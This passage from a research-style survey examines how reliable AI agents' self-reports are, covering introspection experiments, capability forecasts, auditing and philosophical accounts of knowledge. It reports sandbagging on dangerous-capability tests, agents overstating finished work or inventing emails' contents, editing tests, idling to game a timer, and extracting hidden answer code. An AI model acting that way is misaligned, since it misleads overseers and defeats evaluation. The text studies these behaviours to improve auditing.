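This casts doubt on the explanation for Binder and colleagues' result but doesn't refute it. Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models barely beat a simple guess before such training. Researchers could settle the matter by training a model nearly identical to Llama 70B on the same data about Llama's behaviour. If that model predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, similarity would explain the advantage. The test with changed behaviour can't replace this one, because a nearly identical model also trained on Claude's answers might have shifted in the same way.

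### A stricter definition

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define an AI as introspecting when it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Song and colleagues were responding to Comşa and Shanahan, who proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Under that definition, a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately because of a causal link from the state to the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, is high or low. Song and colleagues compare this to taking a sleeping patient's temperature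 and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The patient can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer.

To test the example, they asked four models for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and none of these judgements was more accurate than chance.

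Taken literally, the stricter definition might also exclude the successes in *Looking Inward*. Anyone with access to Llama can give it the prompt and see what it writes, which takes about as much computation as asking it for a prediction. Song and colleagues still cite that study as evidence of privileged self-access in larger, specially trained models.

Self-reports would be more useful for learning an agent's expectations than its actions. Running the agent shows that it restarts the server, but not whether it gives the restart a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Finding that figure inside the network takes a probe and many labelled examples, which an observer wouldn't need if the agent could report it reliably.

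### Knowing what one is about to say

A model can also appear to know itself when it is only recognising that a question is hard. A student may realise they will probably get an exam question wrong without knowing which wrong answer they will give, and another student could often make the same prediction. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, uses a game to separate self-knowledge from the ability to judge difficulty.

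A model answers a multiple-choice question. Later the researchers show it the question again, tell it that its earlier answer was wrong, and ask for a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said in order to avoid it. In a control condition, they tell the model that its response was lost and ask it to choose again. The score is

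(change rate when told "wrong" − change rate when told "lost") / (100% − change rate when told "lost")

If a model changes 55 percent of its answers in the game and 10 percent in the control, it scores 0.5.

Several models scored above zero, with newer and larger ones generally scoring higher. But a model could also change more answers by choosing at random, by picking an option it considered implausible, or by becoming noisier. The researchers could check the last two explanations in the four models that reveal their probabilities. When these models changed their answers, they picked their original second choice between 44 and 73 percent of the time, so they weren't just picking implausible options. Two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, became less certain during the game, which is consistent with added noise, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became more certain. The researchers conclude that,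 with one exception, the models may be compensating for an inability to anticipate their own answers.

### Planting a state and asking about it

A report about an internal state usually can't be checked, because nobody knows what the state was. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by inserting a known state. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The resulting vector represents the concept of dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

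A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word for it, and then named it correctly. If the word came first, the model could have inferred the thought from its own text. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Neither it nor any other Claude model in public use falsely reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, although some internal versions trained to avoid refusals often did. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable.

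These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". If a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials, a correct report makes an injection at least 87 percent likely, because zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. A denial only lowers the probability of an injection from 50 percent to about 45. In one failed trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked on how calm the ocean was.

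Another of Lindsey's experiments tested the model's claims about its past intentions. Lindsey forced the model to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the activations before the forced word, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say it. Planting a different word, or planting "bread" only after the forced answer, didn't have this effect. The model's claim about its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. But the model also invented reasons why it had thought of bread.

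### What the model notices

In Lindsey's main experiment, "somebody altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two claims by adding trials in which the prompt said the model was obsessed with some concept. The prompt made the situation unusual, but nobody altered the activations.

Like the model in Lindsey's study, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected some injected thoughts with very few false alarms. But they also reported many of the manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The Claude model from Lindsey's study might do better, but they couldn't test it because it is unavailable outside Anthropic.

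They also re-examined a study of whether models can report on conflicts between their beliefs. In that study, a model that had learned that Paris is the capital of France was given text saying the capital was Rome. The original researchers measured how strongly each belief registered across the network's layers, sorted the results into three groups, and had the model predict the group from 30 examples. For one of the two beliefs, Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the model's starting vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 50 percent of the time. This shows that a model could match Llama's accuracy without drawing on its beliefs, though it doesn't prove that Llama used the same shortcut, because the classifier had up to 450 training examples.

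Singh and colleagues also require the report to come from a representation *about* another internal state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations were unusually large could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. The requirement is reasonable for introspection in a strong sense, but an observer gathering evidence doesn't need it. The observer does need the report to track the right state, because an agent that notices only that something is odd can't report what it expected from a restart.

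### States that a report can't reach

Some internal states may guide what a model does without being available for it to report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) presents evidence for this. The researchers measured how small changes in a model's activations affect what it says, now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a direction in the activations for each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to say it. The *J-space* is their name for the activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions.

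The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which typically held only 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and the remainder. When they replaced the J-space part with that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they replaced the remainder instead, keeping the size of the change the same.

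They also ran a version of Lindsey's test, and the model named the planted concept in most trials. That rate isn't comparable with Lindsey's 20 percent, because they started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected something. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model would have noticed the concept without that opening.

Asking a question can change what a model has available to report. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage about past events, it used the past tense correctly, but "past" didn't appear in its J-space. The word appeared once they asked when the events took place. If expectations work the same way, an agent could act on one that it couldn't have reported at the time. If asked about the expectation afterwards, the agent could give a fluent answer that it composed only in response to the question.

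### Do the two sides disagree?

A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, but most of the findings are compatible because the experiments tested different abilities and set different standards. Models can learn to predict their own short answers better than a very different model can, and untrained models show no special access to their own sentence probabilities. Lindsey accepts both findings and interprets the first as a model using its own learned concepts, which doesn't require awareness of its own processing.

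Much of the remaining dispute is about definitions. Comşa and Shanahan count a report that draws on public evidence as introspection, but Song and colleagues don't. Lindsey doesn't claim to have directly shown that models represent their own states, and Singh and colleagues say they are criticising a stronger reading of the results than the original researchers intended.

Two factual questions remain. The first is whether a near twin with the same training could predict a model as accurately as the model predicts itself, and the second is whether Claude can tell an injected thought from a manipulated prompt. The first matters less to an observer who has no near twin to consult, because the agent's report would still give that observer new information even if a twin could do as well.

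### What "I expected this to happen" tells an observer

Suppose an agent restarts the server, the fault clears, and the agent says, "I expected this to happen." None of these experiments tested a claim like this about an earlier expectation of an event outside the model. The closest is the forced-word experiment, which suggests that a claim about the past can draw on an earlier state, but also gives a reason to distrust any explanation that comes with the claim. Reasoning written before an answer can be unreliable too. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models that used hints planted in their prompts acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

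On its own, the statement shows that the agent finds the result unsurprising after seeing it. If the agent recorded no forecast beforehand, an observer could check for hindsight by saving the agent just before the result arrives and making two copies. The observer tells one copy that the restart worked and the other that it failed, then asks each what probability it had given to success. If the agent is reporting an earlier expectation of 0.6, both copies should answer about 0.6. If the first answers 0.9 and the second 0.2, the result is affecting their answers.

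Even if the two answers match, the copies may have worked the figure out again from the error message and the manual rather than remembered it. To test this, the observer could give another model the same record and ask what the agent had probably expected. The observer would also need an independent measure of the agent's expectation, such as a well-tested probe, to compare with both answers. The agent's report adds information only if it is closer to that measure than the other model's estimate is.

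An agent's statement that it didn't expect an outcome deserves at least as much caution. Opus 4.1 missed about four out of five planted thoughts, and an expectation may affect an agent's choices without the agent being able to report it.

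## How accurate agents' claims about their abilities are and how they are audited

An agent can claim that it is able to fix a server before it starts work. This claim is easier to check than a report about what the agent expected earlier, because an observer can assign the task and see whether the agent completes it. Most of the evidence comes from coding, where hidden tests determine whether the agent's program works.

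If the agent states a probability, the observer can score it like any other forecast. But the forecast depends on the agent's skill as well as on the server, and a single score may not show what is wrong with the forecast.

### Overconfident but good at ranking

Suppose an agent states its chance of completing each of ten repair tasks and then attempts them all.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
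|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 99% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 66% |
| Completed | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The agent's forecasts average 85 percent, but it completed only 40 percent of the tasks, so its calibration is poor. Its discrimination is excellent, with an AUROC of about 0.96, because the completed task has the higher forecast in 23 of the 24 possible pairs of a completed task and a failed one.

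A second agent forecasts 40 percent for every task and also completes four. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help in choosing between tasks, and its AUROC is 0.5. The second agent still has the better Brier score, 0.76 against 0.63, because the first agent's exaggeration lowers its score more than its good ranking raises it.

An observer with a record of results can correct the first agent's exaggeration. Treating every forecast above 88 percent as an 80 percent chance, and every lower one as zero, would raise its score on these tasks to 0.92. That score is optimistic because the correction uses the same results it is then scored on. No correction can rank ten tasks that all have the same forecast. However, an agent that chooses which tasks to attempt acts on its own uncorrected forecasts, and the first agent would attempt all ten.

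### Forecasts before the first attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They warned the models in the prompt that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. They then had the models attempt the tasks separately. They switched off extended reasoning because a model that reasoned at length might solve the task before giving its forecast.

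Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was an exception. Overconfidence fell with each more capable Claude model, and AUROC, which measures how well a model's predictions separate the tasks it solves from those it fails, appeared to rise. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

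How models rank on self-knowledge depends on the measure. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* compared AUROC with the M-ratio, which adjusts for how well a model answers the questions, and found that the two measures ranked the same models in opposite orders.

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which human participants and four language models both tended to overestimate how well they would do at trivia, sports predictions and a drawing game. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their coding tasks, so they can't say whether programmers would have forecast any better.

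### Deciding which tasks to attempt

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract was a coding task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model estimated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and saw the result of every contract it accepted. The researchers ran 512 sequences, with tasks chosen so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining every one. A model that accepted every task it could solve and declined the rest would average 50 cents per contract.

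GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its losses. It accepted contracts at nearly the same rate throughout, and its profit stayed around zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it hadn't become better at telling the tasks apart. It could rank them to some extent from the start, and its profit rose because it applied a stricter cut-off to that ranking.

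An earlier companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), calculated how much a better cut-off could earn. When a model can solve half the tasks,

average profit per contract = (T − F) / 2

where T is the share of solvable tasks it accepts and F is the share of unsolvable ones. If GPT-4.1 accepted every task to which it gave more than a 50 percent chance, it would accept them all, so T and F would both be 1 and the profit zero. With the best cut-off, 97 percent, it would earn about 10 cents per contract. Its forecasts did contain some useful information, but only somebody who knew how much it exaggerated could profit from them.

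In the live experiment, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most from experience. But every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even though the models kept failing half the time and were prompted to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the stated forecasts had anything to do with the models' decisions. Nearly all the decisions fitted a rule of accepting a contract if the forecast was above some cut-off, which could vary with the model's earnings so far. At the cut-off *p*, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having earned *w* dollars, then

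p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, an agent that has earned nothing so far and has a cut-off of 0.8 must have u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar is four times as bad for it as gaining a dollar is good. By this calculation, all the models were risk-averse.

The result supports the view that the forecasts guide the decisions, but the calculation assumes that the stated forecasts match real expectations. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its forecasts did. Its choices fit two explanations equally: it may have been cautious about losses, as Barkan and colleagues conclude, or its real expectations may have fallen further than its stated forecasts.

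### Forecasts during a long task

An agent that has worked on a task for an hour should be able to forecast the result better than one that has only read the instructions. Barkan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix reported problems in existing software. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls and gave a new forecast after each call.

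Most of the agents didn't forecast much better as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. They quickly became confident about the tasks they would complete, which at first improved their AUROC, but then their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they would fail as well. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, the final forecast, given after the agent had submitted its work, separated successes from failures significantly better than the first. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

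According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a forecast made midway through a task should give the probability that the whole task will succeed, because several different next steps may be correct. The paper also warns against pooling forecasts from every step and every task. For example, if long runs usually fail, an agent that lowers its forecast by one point per step will get a respectable AUROC without detecting any mistakes.

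### Later models and harder tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 100 harder software tasks. Separate agents, running on the same model as the agent that did the work, forecast whether the work would succeed. One saw only the task and the existing code, and another also saw the finished solution. A third saw the solution too, but was told to look for bugs before forecasting.

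| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after seeing the solution | AUROC before any work | AUROC after seeing the solution | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the solution seems to have made the forecasts slightly less informative. In one case, an agent gave a browser change a 45 percent chance of success because it would be hard to find the exact name of a setting without outside references. An agent that saw the finished code thought the logic looked sound and gave it 82 percent, but the change failed. With 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC are not statistically significant, although all three models show the same pattern.

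Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts, which improved calibration because so many tasks had failed. It is less clear whether it helped the agents recognise failures. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, so it became more pessimistic about both. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, though again the difference could be chance. An ordinary statistical correction improved calibration more than the bug search did. But since GPT's forecasts barely separated successes from failures, its corrected forecasts must mostly be close to 35 percent, like those of the agent that always forecasts 40 percent.

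Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts partway through the work and found the opposite of the Sonnet pattern. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 37 percent at the halfway point and 17 percent at three quarters. The average must have passed the actual success rate of 27 percent between the last two points, but the forecasts fell almost equally on tasks the model would complete and tasks it would fail.

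An agent may also rate work more highly because it is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models gave up to 26 percent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if a user had written it reduced the overconfidence. The evidence for agents is mixed. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than another model's, whereas Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's solutions higher than its own. Both were overconfident whether or not the solutions were their own.

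How overconfident an agent appears also depends on how hard the test is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones. If an agent forecasts a 75 percent chance of success on every task, its forecasts are 40 points too high on a test where it succeeds 35 percent of the time and 20 points too low on one where it succeeds 95 percent of the time. A correction based on the hard test would lower its forecasts, making them even less accurate on the easy one.

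An agent should forecast a zero chance of success on an impossible task. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) measured how often agents went ahead with such tasks. On one of its four benchmarks, the rate ranged from 25.2 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 99.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.5 was relatively good at recognising impossible tasks, although at least one other model completed more of the solvable ones.

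The newest agents also misjudge how long a task will take them. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks and found that their forecasts were mostly too high, whereas people tend to underestimate. When asked afterwards how long they had taken, the agents relied heavily on the record of their work. Removing clues about time from that record increased the typical error fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. These results don't show whether the same agents can forecast if they will succeed, which a supervisor would also want to know.

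Developers could train agents to make better forecasts. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) studies this training and notes that it may change the ability the model is learning to assess. The observer would then have to measure the ability again after training.

### Auditing a claim

An auditor can check an agent's claim of ability without relying on any forecast, for example a claim that it can restore a server from a backup.

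1. Turn the claim into a task with a clear test for success, such as "the database contains every record from last night's backup".
2. Fix the tools, permissions and effort allowed. An agent may be able to restore the backup in an hour with valid credentials, and unable to do it in five minutes or without them.
3. Write down the agent's forecast before it starts.
4. Run the task, repeatedly if possible, and check the result with something the agent can't alter.
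5. Compare the results with the claim and the forecast.

An agent can pass a poor test without having the ability in question. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on a task for a set time, and GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of that time in 63 percent of its runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs they reviewed in detail, the agent appeared to finish its work and then slept. Measuring time alone would not have distinguished this from working. The researchers kept the timer and the grader outside the agent's environment, so the agent couldn't change the recorded time.

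Repeated runs also let the auditor check a stated probability. If the agent forecasts a 90 percent chance of success but completes only 12 of 20 runs, the auditor has good reason to reject the claim, because an agent with a true rate of 90 percent would complete 12 or fewer in only about one of every 2,400 such audits.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

An agent has an ability if some reasonable way of asking for it works, so restoring the backup once under fair conditions is enough to show that the agent can do it. If the agent doesn't restore the backup, it may lack the ability, but the instructions may also have been unclear, or the agent may have needed another attempt or not tried. To establish that it lacks the ability, an auditor would have to show that every reasonable way of asking fails, and an auditor can try only a few of them.

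Auditors can estimate an agent's success rate more accurately by running more attempts. An agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row. After 60 failures in a row, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below about 5 percent, but only for the prompt and tools tested. Even a low rate may matter, because an attacker who can try 100 times, with a 5 percent chance each time, will almost certainly succeed at least once.

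Auditors can also try better prompts or train the model a little on similar tasks. Training reveals abilities that no prompt brings out, but if the score rises, the auditor has to determine whether the training revealed an ability or taught it. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model much chemistry, but they may well teach it the test's answer format.

A success can also be misleading, because the agent may have guessed correctly, seen the answers in training, or exploited a flaw in the test. A single legitimate success shows that the agent can do the task but doesn't show that it will do so reliably.

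### Models that underperform on purpose

An agent that deliberately does badly on a test is *sandbagging*. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a poor result may lead a developer to release a model with fewer safeguards. To find out how well auditors can detect sandbagging, researchers build models that underperform on certain tests and check that the models still have the ability. In 2024, Greenblatt and co-authors showed that training such models on a few good examples often recovered the full ability.

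Recovering a hidden ability is easier than working out which models are hiding one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team of researchers prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three performed normally but had odd behaviors that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to identify the two underperformers.

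| What the auditors could do | Time allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Read transcripts, try prompts, use probes | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Also train the models | 80 further person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors caught one underperformer, missed the other and wrongly accused all three normal models. They judged one model of five correctly, while tossing a coin for each would get 2.5 right on average. They relied too much on transcripts and prompts, so they mistook the harmless habits for evidence of underperformance. Probes for deception correctly flagged one underperformer, but they also flagged the harmless habits.

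Training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct example from the same test brought both underperformers up to their full ability and exposed the one the auditors had missed. But it sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Training on examples from *other* tests didn't work. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that before developers measure a model, they train it on examples from the test itself to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they suspect any.

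These results come from one team of auditors and only a few models, so they can't establish a general detection rate. The first team also built its models to fool auditors. A model that came to underperform through its own reasoning might reveal this in its written thoughts, or it might resist the training. The method that worked best requires a correct example of the task, so auditors can't use it for tasks that no one knows how to do.

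Overconfidence may make sandbagging easier to detect. Suppose an agent believes it could pass 90 of 100 tasks, can really pass 60, and wants to score 45. If it fails half the tasks at random, it scores 30, which may be suspiciously low. In simulations based on models' actual forecasts, Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 would score below much weaker models when aiming for GPT-4.1's score. Overconfidence helps detection only if the test includes tasks that are too hard for the agent, and it will stop helping if agents learn to forecast accurately.

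### What agents say they have done

An agent's report on finished work is also a claim that an observer can check against a log. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. Coding agents now usually have such tools, and their false reports more typically describe real work but overstate what it achieved.

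*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3 percent of the unfaithful claims it identified overstated how well the task had gone. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking. Another rebuilt a plugin, saw it start correctly with a simulated client, and gave a stronger assurance than this test supported. The logs would confirm that both agents did the work they described, so to catch such errors an auditor has to know what the user wanted and check whether it happened.

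Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build or improve other agents and compared their final reports with the record. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial success contradicted the record, though with so few reports the true rate could still be as high as about 13 percent.

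Simple dishonest shortcuts are uncommon in some tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave fourteen agent setups small coding jobs where a shortcut would look like a finished solution. In 12 runs, most never reported a shortcut as a finished job, while Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did so twice. The agents differed far more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along with the user in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction, which Claude Code never did.

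Judging an agent's claims by the log alone can also make honest reports look false. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, coding tasks that were impossible because one of the tests contradicted the others. In the first 12 runs, the model reported nine tasks as done after changing the contradictory test. Judged by the log alone, these were nine false claims, but all nine reports mentioned the change, for example by describing it as fixing a typo. That description was too favorable, but a supervisor who read the report would have known about the edit. When the instructions prohibited changing the tests and told the model to say so if they couldn't all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs.

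Automatic checks of agents' reports need to be checked themselves. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, a first pass flagged 15 reports for claiming too much, and closer inspection confirmed 13. Some claims can't be verified from a log. AI Digest, which runs public trials of AI agents, describes in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* how agents promoting a game by email invented user numbers and quotations from satisfied teachers. The log would show that the agents sent the emails, but checking the contents would require records of who had used the game.

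Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to do this and tested it on five evaluations of whether it made things up. The model invented something and admitted it in 39.2 percent of cases, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9 percent, so it confessed to about 93 percent of its inventions. In another 11 percent of cases, it confessed when it had invented nothing, so about one confession in five was false. A model also can't confess to a mistake it doesn't know it has made, such as uploading work to the wrong branch.

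### Three time horizons for one model

Even when an auditor has a complete log, the measured ability can depend on how the auditor chooses to score it. METR summarises a model's ability as its *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) began such an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task prohibited as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

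| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that over 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. To see how the choice of scoring has this effect, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two as intended, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if the auditor discards the five tasks it cheated on, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success.

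Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved by permitted means, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that copied an answer might also have been able to work it out. Counting cheating as success may overstate it, because finding the answer in hidden code doesn't show that the model could have done the task without it. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. In an earlier evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had been able to place the time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes.

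METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another auditor could get different results from the same model and tasks. METR judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's account before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

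## When an accurate expectation counts as knowledge

An observer can use logs and repeated runs to establish that an agent's forecasts usually come true, but not why they do. An agent that took its estimated success rate from a different machine's manual could be right for years without learning anything about its own server. Philosophers have long studied the difference between knowing something and just being right about it, and an observer could turn several of their proposals into tests for AI agents.

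### Justified true belief

The usual starting point is the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. It holds that a subject S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true,
2. S believes P, and
3. S is justified in believing P.

The third condition rules out lucky guesses. If William is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he was right but didn't know it would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the idea that philosophers once widely accepted this analysis is something of a fiction, since its twentieth-century critics did the most to spell it out.

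Belief here means having settled the question, which takes more than thinking something likely. An agent that gives a restart a 0.6 probability of working doesn't believe in this sense that the restart will work, so the agent can't know that. It may still know that restarts clear about six faults in ten.

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described cases that meet all three conditions but don't seem to be knowledge. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by coincidence. In the eighth century, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a similar case in which thirsty travellers see a mirage, walk to the spot and find water under a rock.

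### A restart that works for another reason

An agent can get into Smith's position by reading an outdated file. Suppose a server fails, and its status file lists a memory leak. Restarts reliably clear leaks because they empty the memory, and the file has been right for a year, so the agent gives a restart a 0.97 probability of fixing the server. But an engineer fixed the leak last week, and the program that updates the file crashed before recording the fix. The server is failing because a dead process left a lock on the database. A restart also removes the lock, so restarting the server still works.

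The agent's expectation was true, guided its choice and had good grounds. Its forecast scores well, its answer matches its behaviour, and a probe of its activations would find the same expectation. An observer would discover the problem only by asking what the expectation was based on and checking the file against the server's memory. If the next fault is a full disk, which a restart doesn't clear, the file will still list a leak and the agent will be just as confident that a restart will work.

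### Applying the definitions to language models

An observer has to decide what counts as a machine's beliefs and justification before testing it for knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models and turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests of what a model knows. On this account, a model believes a statement if it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. The model is justified if it can provide a sound rationale, or if researchers can trace the belief to training data that states it.

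They tried the tests on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, by asking whether platypuses are mammals. The model answered yes and explained why, so it passed the test for justified true belief. It failed a test that ignores justification but requires a model's beliefs to be consistent, because it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. That requirement seems too strict, since many people who know that platypuses are mammals would make the same mistake. The justification test may be too easy, because a model can write a correct explanation that played no part in producing its answer.

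Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. When they asked whether language models know things in practice, 54 percent of the philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent yes. The two groups agreed more about definitions, and most people in both favoured defining knowledge as belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth. The opinions about language models concerned those of 2024, so they are a poor guide to what researchers would say about current agents.

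None of the five definitions requires that the belief would still have been true if circumstances had been slightly different. Much philosophical work since Gettier has tried to state a condition of that kind.

### No false premise

A simpler fix is to require that a belief not rest on anything false. Smith's belief fails this condition because he inferred it from the false belief that Jones owned a Ford, and the agent's belief fails because the agent inferred it from the false belief that a leak still existed.

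An observer could apply the condition by finding out which inputs the agent's forecast depends on and then checking whether each one is correct. For example, the observer could delete the mention of the leak from the status file on a copy of the server. If the agent's forecast drops from 97 percent to 50 percent, the agent was relying on the file, and the observer can check the server's memory to see that the file was wrong.

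This test misses some lucky beliefs. In a well-known example, Henry drives through a county full of façades that look like barns from the road, and happens to look at the only real barn. He hasn't inferred anything from a falsehood, but most people would say he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn. An agent could face the same situation if 99 of a company's hundred servers ran a dummy program that always replies "backup intact". If the agent happened to query the only real one, every input it used would be true, but it would still be right by luck.

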